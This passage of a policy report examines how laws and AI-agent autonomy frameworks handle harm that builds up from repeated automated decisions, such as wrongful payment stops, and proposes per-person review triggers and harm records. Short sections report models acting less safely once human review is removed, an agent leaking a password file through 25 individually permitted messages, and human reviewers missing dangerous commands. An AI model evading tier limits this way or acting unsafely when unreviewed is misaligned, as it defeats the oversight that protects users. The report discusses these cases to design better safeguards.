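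Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers US federal agencies' own use of AI, but not its use by banks and platforms. It treats a use of AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. The memorandum has no rule for adding up effects that are each too small to be significant.

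### Consequential decisions in California and Colorado

Two US states regulate private companies' automated decisions by the kind of decision made. Both sets of rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

California's rules cover a "significant decision", which means providing or denying services such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People then have the right to be notified, to get information about the decision and, with exceptions, to opt out. The business must also assess the risks of the processing and review that assessment at least every three years. Zweifel-Keegan notes that many systems are outside the rules because the underlying privacy law is limited. For example, the law exempts personal data that federal financial-privacy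 law already covers, which includes much of what a bank holds about its customers.

In May 2026, Colorado repealed its law on high-risk AI systems before it took effect and replaced it with one on "consequential decisions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* defines an adverse outcome as a decision that, for example, ends or materially restricts a consumer's access to a service. The software must have materially influenced the decision. According to the law firm ZwillGen, this means the software was more than a trivial factor and actually affected the outcome.

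The company must then notify the consumer within 30 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Consumers may correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that consumers cannot sue.

The change of unit had a drawback. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the annual impact assessments the old law would have required of companies. Each notice covers one decision about one person, while an annual assessment would at least have given companies an occasion to look for people who kept receiving notices.

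In Colorado, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, but not if the violation was knowing or "repeated", as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. "Repeated" here refers to breaches of the law, such as missing notices. A company that wrongly restricts the same customer ten times may still have complied with the notice duty if it sent a proper notice each time.

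Business groups want the exception kept narrow. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that "repeated" should mean systemic or uncorrected non-compliance, not isolated errors. That is a reasonable concern for a company that sends a million notices and loses two. This definition would still allow action on behalf of a customer whose notices never arrive, since a failure that happens five times to the same person has evidently not been corrected.

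### Five two-day holds

Suppose an automated fraud check holds a cleaner's wages five times in one year. Each time, the payments company releases them after two days with an apology. For the three government rules, suppose instead that an agency's software holds her benefit payment.

| Rule | What it rates | Does it cover the first hold? | Does the fifth change the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intended use of an AI system | Not as high-risk, if the tool mainly detects fraud | No |
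| GDPR and UK equivalent | Effect of an automated decision on a person | Only if the effect is significant | Left open, but her situation may have changed |
| Canada's directive | A project, by the effects of its decisions | Yes, probably at a low level | Not automatically |
| Australia's table | A use of AI, by severity and reach | Yes, probably as insignificant or minor | Left open |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A use of AI, by the effects of its decisions | Only if such decisions have a significant effect | Left open |
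| California | A significant decision | Unclear whether a delay is a denial | No stated change |
| Colorado | A consequential decision | Only if the restriction is material | Only if the company keeps breaking the law |

None of these rules explicitly requires more care for a fifth hold than for the first. Data-protection law offers the best argument for requiring it. Suppose the cleaner begins the year with $300 in savings, and each hold costs her $75 in wages because she takes unpaid time off to sort it out. After four holds her savings are gone, so the fifth makes her miss the rent. The fifth decision may then have a significant effect on her even though the first did not. Repetition matters here only because it has changed her circumstances. A customer with $20,000 in savings could have twenty holds without any of them becoming significant in this way.

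The cleaner may have trouble using this argument. The company must know, or be willing to learn, that she has run out of money. If an employee took a meaningful part in each hold, the rules on solely automated decisions would not apply. If they do apply, they entitle her to have a person review the fifth hold, but not the whole year.

In Colorado, the company has up to 30 days to send a notice, so the notice may arrive four weeks after the money. If the law covers these holds and the company sends no notices, it may have committed five violations. ArentFox Schiff gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, so repeated violations could raise the total to $100,000. However, the cleaner could not sue under the Act for her $375.

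An Australian agency has more discretion. One hold resembles the table's example of "brief inconvenience", which is rated insignificant. A year of holds might fit "considerable access challenges for a modest number of users", which is rated moderate. Two careful officials could easily disagree, because the table doesn't specify whether to rate each hold separately or the year's holds together.

### Legal criticism of the unit

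*Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2025) examines rules in the United States, the EU and Japan and finds that they omit some kinds of harm or don't account for how harms accumulate. As a result, companies can avoid legal duties when each harm looks trivial. For example, a hundred unauthorised collections of personal data may reveal a great deal about someone, even though each one may reveal little. Lu proposes impact assessments that require developers to address the accumulated harm.

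Lu is mostly concerned with losses of privacy, autonomy, equality and safety that build up unnoticed across millions of people. A developer could add up these losses over the whole population and miss that 2,000 customers bear most of them. She recognises that impact assessments often focus on the collective, so she also wants stronger individual rights and disclosure duties.

Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, traces the problem to risk regulation itself, meaning laws that measure and reduce the likely harm from a technology, usually on the assumption that people will go on using it. Such laws deal with populations and systems. They smooth out differences between individuals, often by taking an average person as the standard, and they may let benefits to everyone else outweigh a very large harm to one person. They also work best on harms that are easy to measure, so the cleaner's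 $75 is easier to include in an assessment than her fear of losing her home.

Kaminski's other main complaint is that risk regulation seldom compensates people who have been hurt or lets them bring a claim. Regulators also lose information, because lawsuits reveal harms that the original assessment missed. Without lawsuits, the rules may not change.

She thinks risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways, and she does not conclude that governments should abandon it. She also does not expect ordinary lawsuits to fill the gap in the United States, where courts have difficulty with small cumulative harms and uncertain causes. Her article discusses a draft of the AI Act that gave affected people no individual rights. The final Act gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, which might help someone correct an error but does not compensate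 them for the harm the error caused.

### Why rules rate systems and uses

Predictability is a strong reason to assign risk classes to systems and uses. A company that sells benefits software can read the list in Annex III and know its duties before it writes any code. The European Commission adds that the classification has the same effect in every member state and spares most systems unnecessary burdens. If the class depended on each person's history, the same software could be high-risk for the cleaner and low-risk for her neighbour, and the company that built it could not know which.

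Rating a system by its purpose also lets someone assess it before it hurts anybody. The provider must classify it before putting it on the market. A rule that depended only on accumulated harm would not have helped the HMRC claimants until they had already lost money.

The third reason is privacy. An assessor can classify a credit-scoring tool without knowing anyone's name, but adding up one person's harm requires a record of what happened to her and perhaps of her savings, health and children. Some people would reasonably prefer an occasional wrongful hold to a company keeping such a file.

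These are good reasons to assess systems before deployment, but they don't show that the assessment should stop there. EU radiation law controls the equipment and the work in advance, and also limits each worker's total dose. The dose from all the authorised work that exposes her must normally stay below 20 millisieverts a year. Employers have to measure the doses of the most exposed workers individually and keep the records. Radiation is easier to add up than the effects of automated decisions, however, because a badge measures the dose in an agreed unit, and there is no agreed unit for effects such as a missed rent payment and a month of worry.

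## Setting an AI system's autonomy by cumulative harm

Laws mostly attach safeguards to whole systems or kinds of decision, while frameworks for AI agents, most of them voluntary, often attach them to single actions. A customer-service agent may look up an order, send a reply and issue a refund within a minute, and its owner can give it more freedom for some of these actions than for others. Such a framework could also take into account how earlier actions have already affected the customer, but the main ones published in 2026 don't.

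### Rating each action

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, sorts an agent's actions into four tiers by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo. The agent takes minor, reversible actions alone and logs them. It also takes medium-stakes actions without prior approval, but notifies the user, who can still revoke them. High-stakes actions need a person's approval first. The agent may not take catastrophic actions unless several people authorise them. In finance, for example, Bahidika puts reading a balance in the lowest tier and paying a scheduled bill in the next, while a transfer above a set amount needs approval.

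Other frameworks use much the same two measures. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a human, depending on its reversibility and impact. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The test for unusual behaviour would not help the nurse who sends money abroad every payday, because by the seventh month a stop on her account is no longer unusual.

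*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable, by relaxing approval requirements. But reliability is usually an average over everyone the agent affects. If software wrongly stops only 0.2% of payments, developers might well give it more autonomy over all customers, including those whose payments it repeatedly stops by mistake.

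The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a whole agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, whatever its other scores. One dimension is "aggregation risk", which the rubric describes as harm through accumulation. Its top score is for "cross-session or inferential" aggregation, so it seems mainly to concern agents that piece together sensitive facts from scattered data. Another dimension, "blast radius", gives the lowest score to harm that affects a single user. In the framework's illustrative scoring, a typical transaction agent gets 1 for aggregation, blast radius and reversibility, and falls in the middle tier. Software that stopped the same customer fifty times could get the same scores.

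In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models become more careful when an action becomes riskier. They took 157 records of agents using tools and changed one circumstance at a time, such as how many people or systems the action affects, whether anyone can reverse it, or whether anyone reviews it before it takes effect. Twenty models chose the next action. When the researchers removed the review, 45 of 86 responses that had been safe became unsafe. When they increased the number of people or systems affected, 14 of 78 safe responses did. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own caution in place of an outside limit. The test can't detect repeated harm, because it ends after one action and measures scale by how many people that action affects, not by how many earlier actions affected the same person.

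The supervising human in these frameworks is generally the agent's user or owner, as on the autonomy scales described earlier. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, looks instead at who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. Under its rules, an automatic suspension has no human in the loop. The person harmed never counts as that human, so a customer's right to complain afterwards does not make the payments company's software supervised.

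### Running totals for a session or a mission

Bahidika recognises that rating actions one by one can miss their combined effect, and calls this problem tier laundering. An agent might read a file of passwords and then send its contents out in 25 small messages. The rules may allow each step, but together the steps leak data, which the agent should never do on its own. Bahidika proposes keeping running counts of an agent's changes, external actions and sensitive reads, and moving its next action to a higher tier once a count passes a limit. The idea is untested, and the counts cover only one session. If the nurse's January and February stops happen in separate sessions, the counts restart from zero for the second stop.

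Bahidika also applied the tiers to 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. Of these, 121 (68%) fell into the lowest tier and 41 (23%) into the highest. All 41 had caused tangible harm, and Bahidika thinks the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced it in the 26 where the system had medium or high autonomy. This is weak evidence, because the tiers depended on the harm that had occurred, which nobody would have known beforehand. The paper also puts the other 15 in the highest tier at one point and in the "notify" tier at another. The review cannot show how often small actions add up, because a database of notable incidents is unlikely to include a person whom software has inconvenienced ten times.

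Three other proposals keep a running total, but not for the person affected:

- Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, add up an agent's permitted actions over one task.
- *The Controllability Trap* (2026) would give military agents a budget of irreversible consequences for each mission, and make them pause for a commander's authorisation once they have spent it.
- *Insuring Every Action* (2026) charges each action against a shrinking reserve.

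Reducing a system's autonomy when a count reaches a limit is technically ordinary, and the programming agent Claude Code already does it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check blocks risky commands, and that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) instead estimates one agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity and its blast radius, then extends the analysis to fleets of agents that share a model. None of these frameworks adds up the harm to each affected person.

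### Designing a review trigger

The payments company could do so with a review trigger, a preset amount of cumulative harm or number of adverse actions at which a human must decide. It first has to choose the period over which to count them. The software stops the nurse once every payday, so she would never reach the trigger in a rolling month but would reach it in February if the company used a rolling year.

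The company next decides which stops count toward the trigger. It may never learn of most wrongful stops, so counting only those that staff have confirmed could miss many customers, even though it seems fairest. About 13,700 customers have two or more wrongful stops in the year, but if the company discovers a random tenth of wrongful stops, only about 360 customers will have two known ones. Counting every stop would include real fraudsters. A reasonable compromise is to count each stop until someone shows that it was justified. The company could also count losses, so that a customer who reports a missed rent payment reaches the trigger after a single stop.

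The right trigger depends partly on how well the number of wrongful stops identifies high-risk customers. In the uneven year, few customers with one wrongful stop belong to the high-risk group, but 87% of those with two or more do. Two is therefore a sensible trigger for this company, because after a second wrongful stop, bad luck is no longer the likelier explanation.

The response should suit the decision. A payment company could have an analyst decide on the customer's next flagged transfer before the software stops it. Or it could pause the faulty rule for everyone who shares the customer's relevant trait, such as regularly sending part of their wages to the same relative. This also protects people the software has not yet stopped, but somebody must first identify the trait. A benefit agency could instead give notice and keep paying while the claimant replies, as HMRC now does for everyone.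 Notice works badly against payment fraud because a thief can empty an account in minutes.

The company also needs a default for when no analyst is available. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action if its human supervisors can't be reached. Here the agent's action is stopping a transfer, so denying it means letting the transfer go through. The company might accept that for a $200 transfer that resembles earlier ones, but not for a $20,000 transfer to a stranger.

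Finally, the count has to fall eventually, or one bad year would entitle a customer to human review for life. A stop can drop out of the count after twelve months, or earlier if the company proves it was justified. But flags that an analyst overrules should stay in the count for the same twelve months. Otherwise the nurse's count would fall to one the next January, and the software could stop her again.

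### The workload in the uneven year

Suppose all counts start at zero and the company requires human review of every stop after a customer's second. Of the 13,700 customers who reach that point, about 6,500 have at least one further wrongful stop during the year. Analysts would review about 10,600 of the 100,000 wrongful stops, plus an unknown number of justified ones.

| Human review of every stop after a customer's | Customers helped | Wrongful stops reviewed | Hours at 15 minutes each |
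|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13,700 | 24,400 | 6,100 |
| Second | 6,500 | 10,600 | 2,650 |
| Third | 2,800 | 4,100 | 1,000 |

The trigger protects the worst-hit people well. If the analysts always decide correctly, nobody has more than two wrongful stops in the year, so the nurse has two instead of twelve. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrongful stops a person has, preventing those 10,600 stops removes about 36% of the total harm.

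Review does not reach the other 89,400 wrongful stops because each is a customer's first or second. About 60,000 of them fall on ordinary customers, who rarely have a third. High-risk customers also have to go through two wrongful stops before anyone looks at their case, so review reaches only about a quarter of their 40,000 wrongful stops.

Reviewing the wrongful stops would take 2,650 hours, or between one and two full-time jobs. In later years the load would rise to about 24,000 wrongful flags and 6,000 hours, because customers would carry their counts over. If all customers faced equal risk, the trigger would reach only about 150 wrongful stops in the first year. The company therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether its errors are concentrated, because if they are not, the trigger adds little work beyond the justified stops it brings in.

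The software's level of autonomy would also vary by customer. It could keep acting alone for more than 98% of them but would need approval for the rest.

### Limits on each source and each person

Radiation protection has long limited both the dose a person may receive from one source and the dose they may receive in total. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a scientific body whose advice most countries follow, recommends both. ICRP (2007) calls for organisations to optimise protection, meaning to keep doses as low as is reasonable, while restricting each individual's dose. The two restrictions are the dose constraint, which an earlier ICRP draft defines as a "source-related restriction on individual dose", and the dose limit. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, workers may receive an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50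 in any single year. The limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year.

A constraint on each source of harm and a limit on each person's total catch different problems. Suppose a contractor works at three nuclear plants every year, and each plant keeps her dose from its own work to 10 millisieverts. All three meet their constraints, but her total of 30 millisieverts a year exceeds the limit. A cap on the error rate of payment checks resembles the constraint, and a review trigger resembles the limit.

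The comparison has two difficulties besides agreeing on a unit. First, regulators add up doses on the assumption that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* explains. Two doses of 5 millisieverts then count the same as one of 10, but two wrongful stops may do more than twice the harm of one if they overlap. Second, the payments company has to separate wrongful stops from justified ones before adding them up. Nobody has to investigate each radiation exposure in this way, because a dose counts whether or not the work was worthwhile.

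An employer can often move a worker who is near the radiation dose limit to other duties. The payments company can't stop checking a customer altogether, because thieves, unlike radiation, would adapt to the limit and look for accounts like hers.

Radiopaedia's *Dose limits* notes that radiation dose limits do not apply to medical exposures, where the person who receives the dose generally gets the benefit. A fraud check that mostly protects the customer's own money is somewhat like an X-ray, so she might reasonably accept more stops than a customer whose stops mostly protect other people.

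### The case for and against cumulative tiers

A company can justify counting even if it cares only about the cost of each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares c, the cost of reviewing an action, with h, the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. In the simplest case, the company should review every action if h is greater than c and none otherwise. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, at a rate β, the best share to leave unreviewed is:

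a* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

This applies when h is less than c and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions alone, and one whose expected harm is 80% of that cost should take 8% alone.

The formula uses one value of h for all of an agent's actions, but a company could estimate h for each customer. Suppose a review costs $5, a wrongful stop does $10 of harm, and 30% of stops are wrongful. The expected harm of an unreviewed stop is $3, so review isn't worth its cost. If a customer's last two stops were both wrongful, the next might have an 80% chance of being wrongful too. The expected harm is then $8, and review is worthwhile. This result requires only a better estimate of h, not a view about fairness. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off, or thinks that repeated stops do increasing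 harm, has a further reason to review.

By the same arithmetic, a trigger may not be worth using. Reviewing the 10,600 wrongful stops would cost $53,000 and prevent at most $106,000 of harm. If analysts also had to review more than 10,600 justified stops, the reviews would cost more than they saved, unless later stops do more harm than the first. Analysts might also do more good elsewhere, since catching one mistaken account closure could prevent more harm than releasing a hundred small transfers.

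Cumulative tiers also make a system less predictable. Two customers may send the same amount to the same country on the same day, and only one will get a human decision. Her history is a good reason to treat her differently, but staff have to be able to explain the difference to the other customer. A company could also start to treat the trigger as permission to make two mistakes per person. Radiation rules guard against a similar problem by requiring employers to keep reducing doses below the limit where they reasonably can. In July 2026 the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2026) proposed replacing that requirement while keeping the limits, a change the Union of Concerned Scientists opposes. A company that adopted a trigger without a duty to reduce its errors would be leaving out the stronger of the two protections.

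On balance, cumulative tiers make sense where one organisation makes frequent decisions about the same people, already holds their records and can check a flag with little effort. They should supplement the rating of each action, since a permanent ban deserves careful review even if it is the platform's first action against the user.

### Gaming, rubber-stamping and other objections

Offenders might use the count to earn lighter treatment. A fraudster could make two odd-looking but honest transfers of $50, wait for staff to clear them, and then send $5,000 of stolen money. The trigger would send that payment to an analyst rather than exempt it from review, but the analyst would see a history of false alarms and might be inclined to trust him. The company can reduce this risk by comparing the new payment with the cleared ones. The nurse's tenth monthly transfer to her parents resembles the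 previous nine, whereas the fraudster's $5,000 transfer is much larger than his earlier ones and goes to a new recipient. The company should also ignore the history if someone has just changed the account's password or phone number, because a thief who takes over an account also gains its history of false alarms.

The evidence on rubber-stamping is more worrying. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) caught it. Testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers may have cared less than real users would because they were not working on their own projects.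 Still, if the payments company's analysts caught wrongful stops as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, the trigger would prevent only about 1,400 of the 10,600.

A small caseload helps reviewers. The 10,600 reviews a year come to about 42 per working day, not counting the justified stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking each reviewer's load and secretly adding known-bad cases to see whether reviewers catch them. IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who decide very quickly or rarely overrule the software.

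Reviewers also need different evidence from what the software used. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. An analyst who sees only the alert on the nurse's transfer may confirm it, while one who sees a year of identical transfers, or phones her, probably won't. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans but only 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections were doubtless matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a whole course of action than at one step.

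The trigger does not protect people from the first harmful decision. The tenant who lost a car loan after one stopped rent payment would never have reached the count of two that activates it, and neither would most of the families whose Child Benefit HMRC wrongly suspended. HMRC needed to ask those families questions before the suspension, which depends on rating the severity of the first decision properly. Counting reported losses as well as stops would get the tenant help sooner, but only after the first loss.

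Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a third stop is not different in kind from a second. The same is true of radiation limits. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no adequate scientific support for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, yet proposes to keep its dose limits. A limit can be useful without marking the point where harm begins, if it makes clear when people must act. The proposal would also let workers exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stays low enough. The payments company could similarly soften its threshold by sending a text message before the second stop and requiring an analyst only from the third.

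The hardest objection concerns harm from several organisations. Suppose two banks have wrongly refused a man because of the same false fraud marker, and he applies to a third. If the third bank must pay for a human review because of those refusals, it pays for the other banks' mistakes and may prefer not to deal with him at all. Radiation law accepts a similar burden, since a plant may have to turn away a contractor because of doses she received elsewhere. But she normally has an employer who must keep track of her total, whereas nobody is responsible for adding up a bank customer's refusals. It would be fairer for each organisation to count its own errors, and for whoever placed the false marker to pay for the reviews it causes. A trigger that covers several organisations would be premature until they have a dependable way to share corrections.

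### Lowering the error rate for everyone

The payments company might do better to spend the money on more accurate software. If the software halved every customer's risk of a wrongful stop, it would prevent 50,000 stops, nearly five times as many as the trigger could in its first year. The number of customers with three or more wrongful stops would fall from about 6,500 to about 1,600. A company that can improve accuracy this much at a reasonable cost should do so before adding a trigger.

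But a lower average may not reduce the risk for everyone. The company could also halve its error rate to 0.1% by preventing 50,000 of the 60,000 wrongful stops that fall on ordinary customers and none of those that fall on the high-risk group. Almost 6,500 people would still have three or more wrongful stops. A result like this is plausible, since Toups and colleagues found that improved systems corrected disproportionately few of the cases that their competitors also failed. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

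Repairing the rule that singles out the high-risk customers would help them more than either measure. If their risk fell to the ordinary level, the company would make about 38,800 fewer wrongful stops, and only about 35 customers in a million would have three or more. The company might let through some additional fraud, but it would not need an analyst to review each payment. The fault is hard to find, and the best place to start is with the customers who reach the trigger. An engineer who reads fifty of their files may notice that most of these customers send wages abroad. For customers whose files show no common trait, human review may be the only protection.

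## Recording errors by person and stopping repeats

An engineer can look for a common trait in fifty customers' cases only if the company has recorded what happened to each customer. Few organisations seem to have many such records. HMRC had no data on how long it took to reinstate a family's payments, and Meta's published rules don't mention keeping a count of its mistakes against each user.

A harm record lists the adverse actions against one person, how the organisation resolved them and the harm they caused that person. Each entry should include a customer number, the name and version of the system that acted, the action and the reason for it, and its start and end dates. It should also include whether the customer contested the action, what staff concluded, any losses staff know of, and every outside organisation that received a flag about the customer.

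Engineers can use the version number to check whether an update fixed a fault, and staff can use the list of recipients to see whom to contact if the flag turns out to be wrong. Many companies already keep a complaints log with some of this information, but it leaves out people who were affected by a mistake and didn't complain.

### Three stops in two months

A nurse who sends half her wages to her parents abroad might have three payments stopped by the end of February, two of them wrongly.

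| | First stop | Second stop | Third stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 48213 | 48213 | 48213 |
| System | Transfer check 6.1 | Card check 2.4 | Transfer check 6.2 |
| Action | Held $1,500 transfer | Blocked $900 card payment | Held $1,500 transfer |
| Reason | Over the foreign-transfer limit | Unusual purchase | Over the foreign-transfer limit |
| Start and end | 29 to 31 January | 12 February, permanent | 26 February to 1 March |
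| Contested | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | Wrongful | Justified | Unresolved, later wrongful |
| Known losses | None | None | $25 late fee |
| Flag sent to | Nobody | Card network | Shared fraud register |
| Stops that count | 1 | 2, then 1 | 2 |

The software opens the first entry in the woman's record when it holds her January transfer. She phones, and an analyst checks her payslip and releases the money.

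On 12 February a thief tries to buy a laptop with her card details. The software blocks the payment and her count rises to two. The company reviews cases at that number, so an analyst gets an alert. An hour later the cardholder confirms by text message that the purchase wasn't hers. The company marks the block as justified, her count falls back to one and the alert closes.

On 26 February version 6.2 of the transfer check, a newer version, holds her payday transfer again. Her count returns to two, and this time the alert stays open. She doesn't complain, and the software releases the money after three days because it has found nothing else suspicious. The analyst who receives the alert rings her, learns that her parents paid a late fee, and marks the stop as wrongful. The analyst can also see that version 6.2 has the same fault as 6.1 and that the fraud register still lists her. If the software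 flags her March transfer, a person will decide whether to stop it.

Until that phone call, nobody knew whether the third stop was a mistake. Releasing a payment doesn't prove that the stop was wrongful, because staff may let a doubtful payment through when the amount is small. The record therefore needs an "unresolved" outcome, and the company should report its errors as a range. For example, if staff have found that two of a customer's six stops were wrongful and one was justified, the customer has had between two and five wrongful stops. Reporting only the two confirmed errors would let the company keep its error count low by investigating fewer stops.

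### Telling people apart

Tracking errors by customer number can split one person's records when they open a second account under a married name, or merge the records of two strangers who share a name. Either mistake distorts the count of errors, and merging also gives one stranger the other's history, which may include real fraud.

Adding a date of birth can still leave some customers with the same name indistinguishable. Suppose 500 of the payments company's million customers share a name and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 60 years. They form 124,750 pairs, each with about a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing a date of birth. The company should therefore expect five or six pairs with the same name and date of birth.

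A third identifier, such as a phone number, would separate most of them. The company should also keep the original entries after joining two records, so staff can undo a bad merge. How certain a match needs to be depends on its use. Sending a case to an analyst because of a doubtful match wastes perhaps 15 minutes, but refusing someone a bank account because of one may do serious harm.

### Errors that nobody appeals

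A company can find errors that appeals miss by picking uncontested cases at random and investigating each one as carefully as it would an appeal.

Suppose the payments company makes 330,000 stops in a year. Customers contest 20,000 of them, and staff find that 15,000 of those were wrongful. Auditors then investigate a random 1,000 of the remaining 310,000 and find that 274 were wrongful. At that rate, the uncontested stops include about 85,000 wrongful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76,000 to 94,000. The total is therefore around 100,000, of which appeals revealed only 15,000. At half an hour per case, the audit takes 500 hours, about a quarter of one analyst's year.

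Unresolved cases are usually a bigger problem than sampling error. If auditors can't settle 200 of the 1,000 cases because customers don't answer the phone, and they find 220 mistakes among the other 800, the true share of mistakes could be anywhere from 22% to 42%, depending on how many of the 200 were also mistakes. The auditors might narrow that range by trying harder to reach customers, but not by enlarging the sample.

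For small payments, the company could instead let a few randomly chosen flagged transfers go through and see whether anyone reports fraud. This gives better evidence than a phone call, but some of those transfers will be thefts, and the company should refund the victims.

The audit shows how many errors the company is missing but identifies only the 274 people in the sample. To find out whether errors repeatedly affect the same people, the company still needs to sample customers rather than stops.

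### Watching error rates as decisions arrive

An annual audit may find a fault eleven months late. Runtime monitoring updates the estimate with each new result while the system is running. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a simple monitor that stores only a running average. If x is 1 when the latest audited stop was wrongful and 0 when it was not, then after t audited stops:

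new average = (x + (t − 1) × old average) ÷ t

The monitor also gives a margin of error. If δ is the accepted chance that the true rate lies outside the margin, then at any single moment:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t)

With δ at 5%, the margin after 1,000 audited stops is about 4.3 percentage points either way. But if someone checks the monitor every day for long enough, the true rate will almost certainly fall outside that margin at some point. Cano and colleagues therefore also give a wider margin that has only a 5% chance of ever being wrong. It is about 9.4 points after 1,000 stops and 3.1 points after 10,000. A company that wants an alarm to run continuously should use the wider margin, or staff will learn to ignore the alarm.

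Both formulas assume that the true error rate stays constant. If an old version of the software was wrong in 20% of 9,000 stops and a new one is wrong in 60% of the next 1,000, the overall average is only 24%, which hides the new version's much higher rate. The company can avoid this by starting a new average for each version. Cano and colleagues describe monitors for some kinds of changing rate, but each needs assumptions about how the rate changes. They explain that no monitor can handle every case.

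These margins are almost useless for judging one customer. After 50 checks, the wider margin is about 39 percentage points either way, so even the nurse's twelve wrongful stops in a year, a rate of 24%, would not set off the alarm. The company should use a monitor for rules that affect many people, such as the limit on foreign transfers, and a plain count for each customer.

### A number for misidentified travellers

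The US government has tried to stop air travellers from being repeatedly mistaken for people on its terrorist watchlist. Until 2009, airlines checked passengers against two parts of that list, which covered people barred from flying and people who needed extra screening. Reservations generally lacked a date of birth, so the airlines' first check used only names, and an innocent person whose name matched one on the list could expect a false match on every trip. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* (2009) reports that seven major airlines sent 476,094 passengers to ticket counters because of false matches in three months of 2008.

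The redress programme, which began in 2007, lets travellers apply to have such mistakes corrected. If officials agree that they have confused a traveller with someone else, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) puts the traveller on a Cleared List. By mid-2008 the list had almost 71,000 entries, but it rarely helped anyone. The DHS Office of Inspector General examined the practices of 21 airlines and found that only one used the list when first checking reservations. Three others used it at the ticket counter.

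TSA fined airlines for missing a passenger on the watchlist but never penalised them for ignoring the Cleared List, so they had little reason to use it. TSA also withheld 64% of the Cleared List's entries because it considered them inactive, although 2,904 of the people in those entries would still have matched the watchlist under the rules airlines had to follow.

The results improved greatly once TSA took over the matching, starting in 2009 and covering all airlines by November 2010. Cleared travellers now enter a seven-digit redress number when they book. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that when people entered the number correctly, the system automatically cleared them nearly 100% of the time. Better passenger data, including dates of birth, must also have prevented many false matches. But the number could work reliably because the agency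 that had accepted the correction now also did the matching.

The number helps only travellers who apply for it and enter it correctly for every booking. When GAO reported, the programme also offered no redress to people whom TSA had confused with someone on its rules-based lists, which cover travellers who fit a suspicious pattern but are not suspected terrorists.

Most people who apply have a problem unrelated to the watchlist. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* counted about 20,000 applications from US citizens and residents between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 concerned the watchlist. Officials had mistaken 21 of those applicants for someone else. Another 88 had been on the watchlist themselves, and officials removed them.

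The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* found at least 22 ways an American might face extra screening or be unable to travel. Fixing one may make little difference to someone who keeps triggering another. Travellers can't easily tell which one caused their screening, because the programme does not explain it. Neither TSA nor the border agency collects data on whether the same people are screened repeatedly, so the near-perfect success rate applies to one kind of match, not to a person's overall experience at airports.

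### Correcting every copy

After the nurse's third stop, the payments company has to change the rule that keeps catching her, tell the fraud register that the flag was wrong, and make sure neither its own software nor the register restores the flag.

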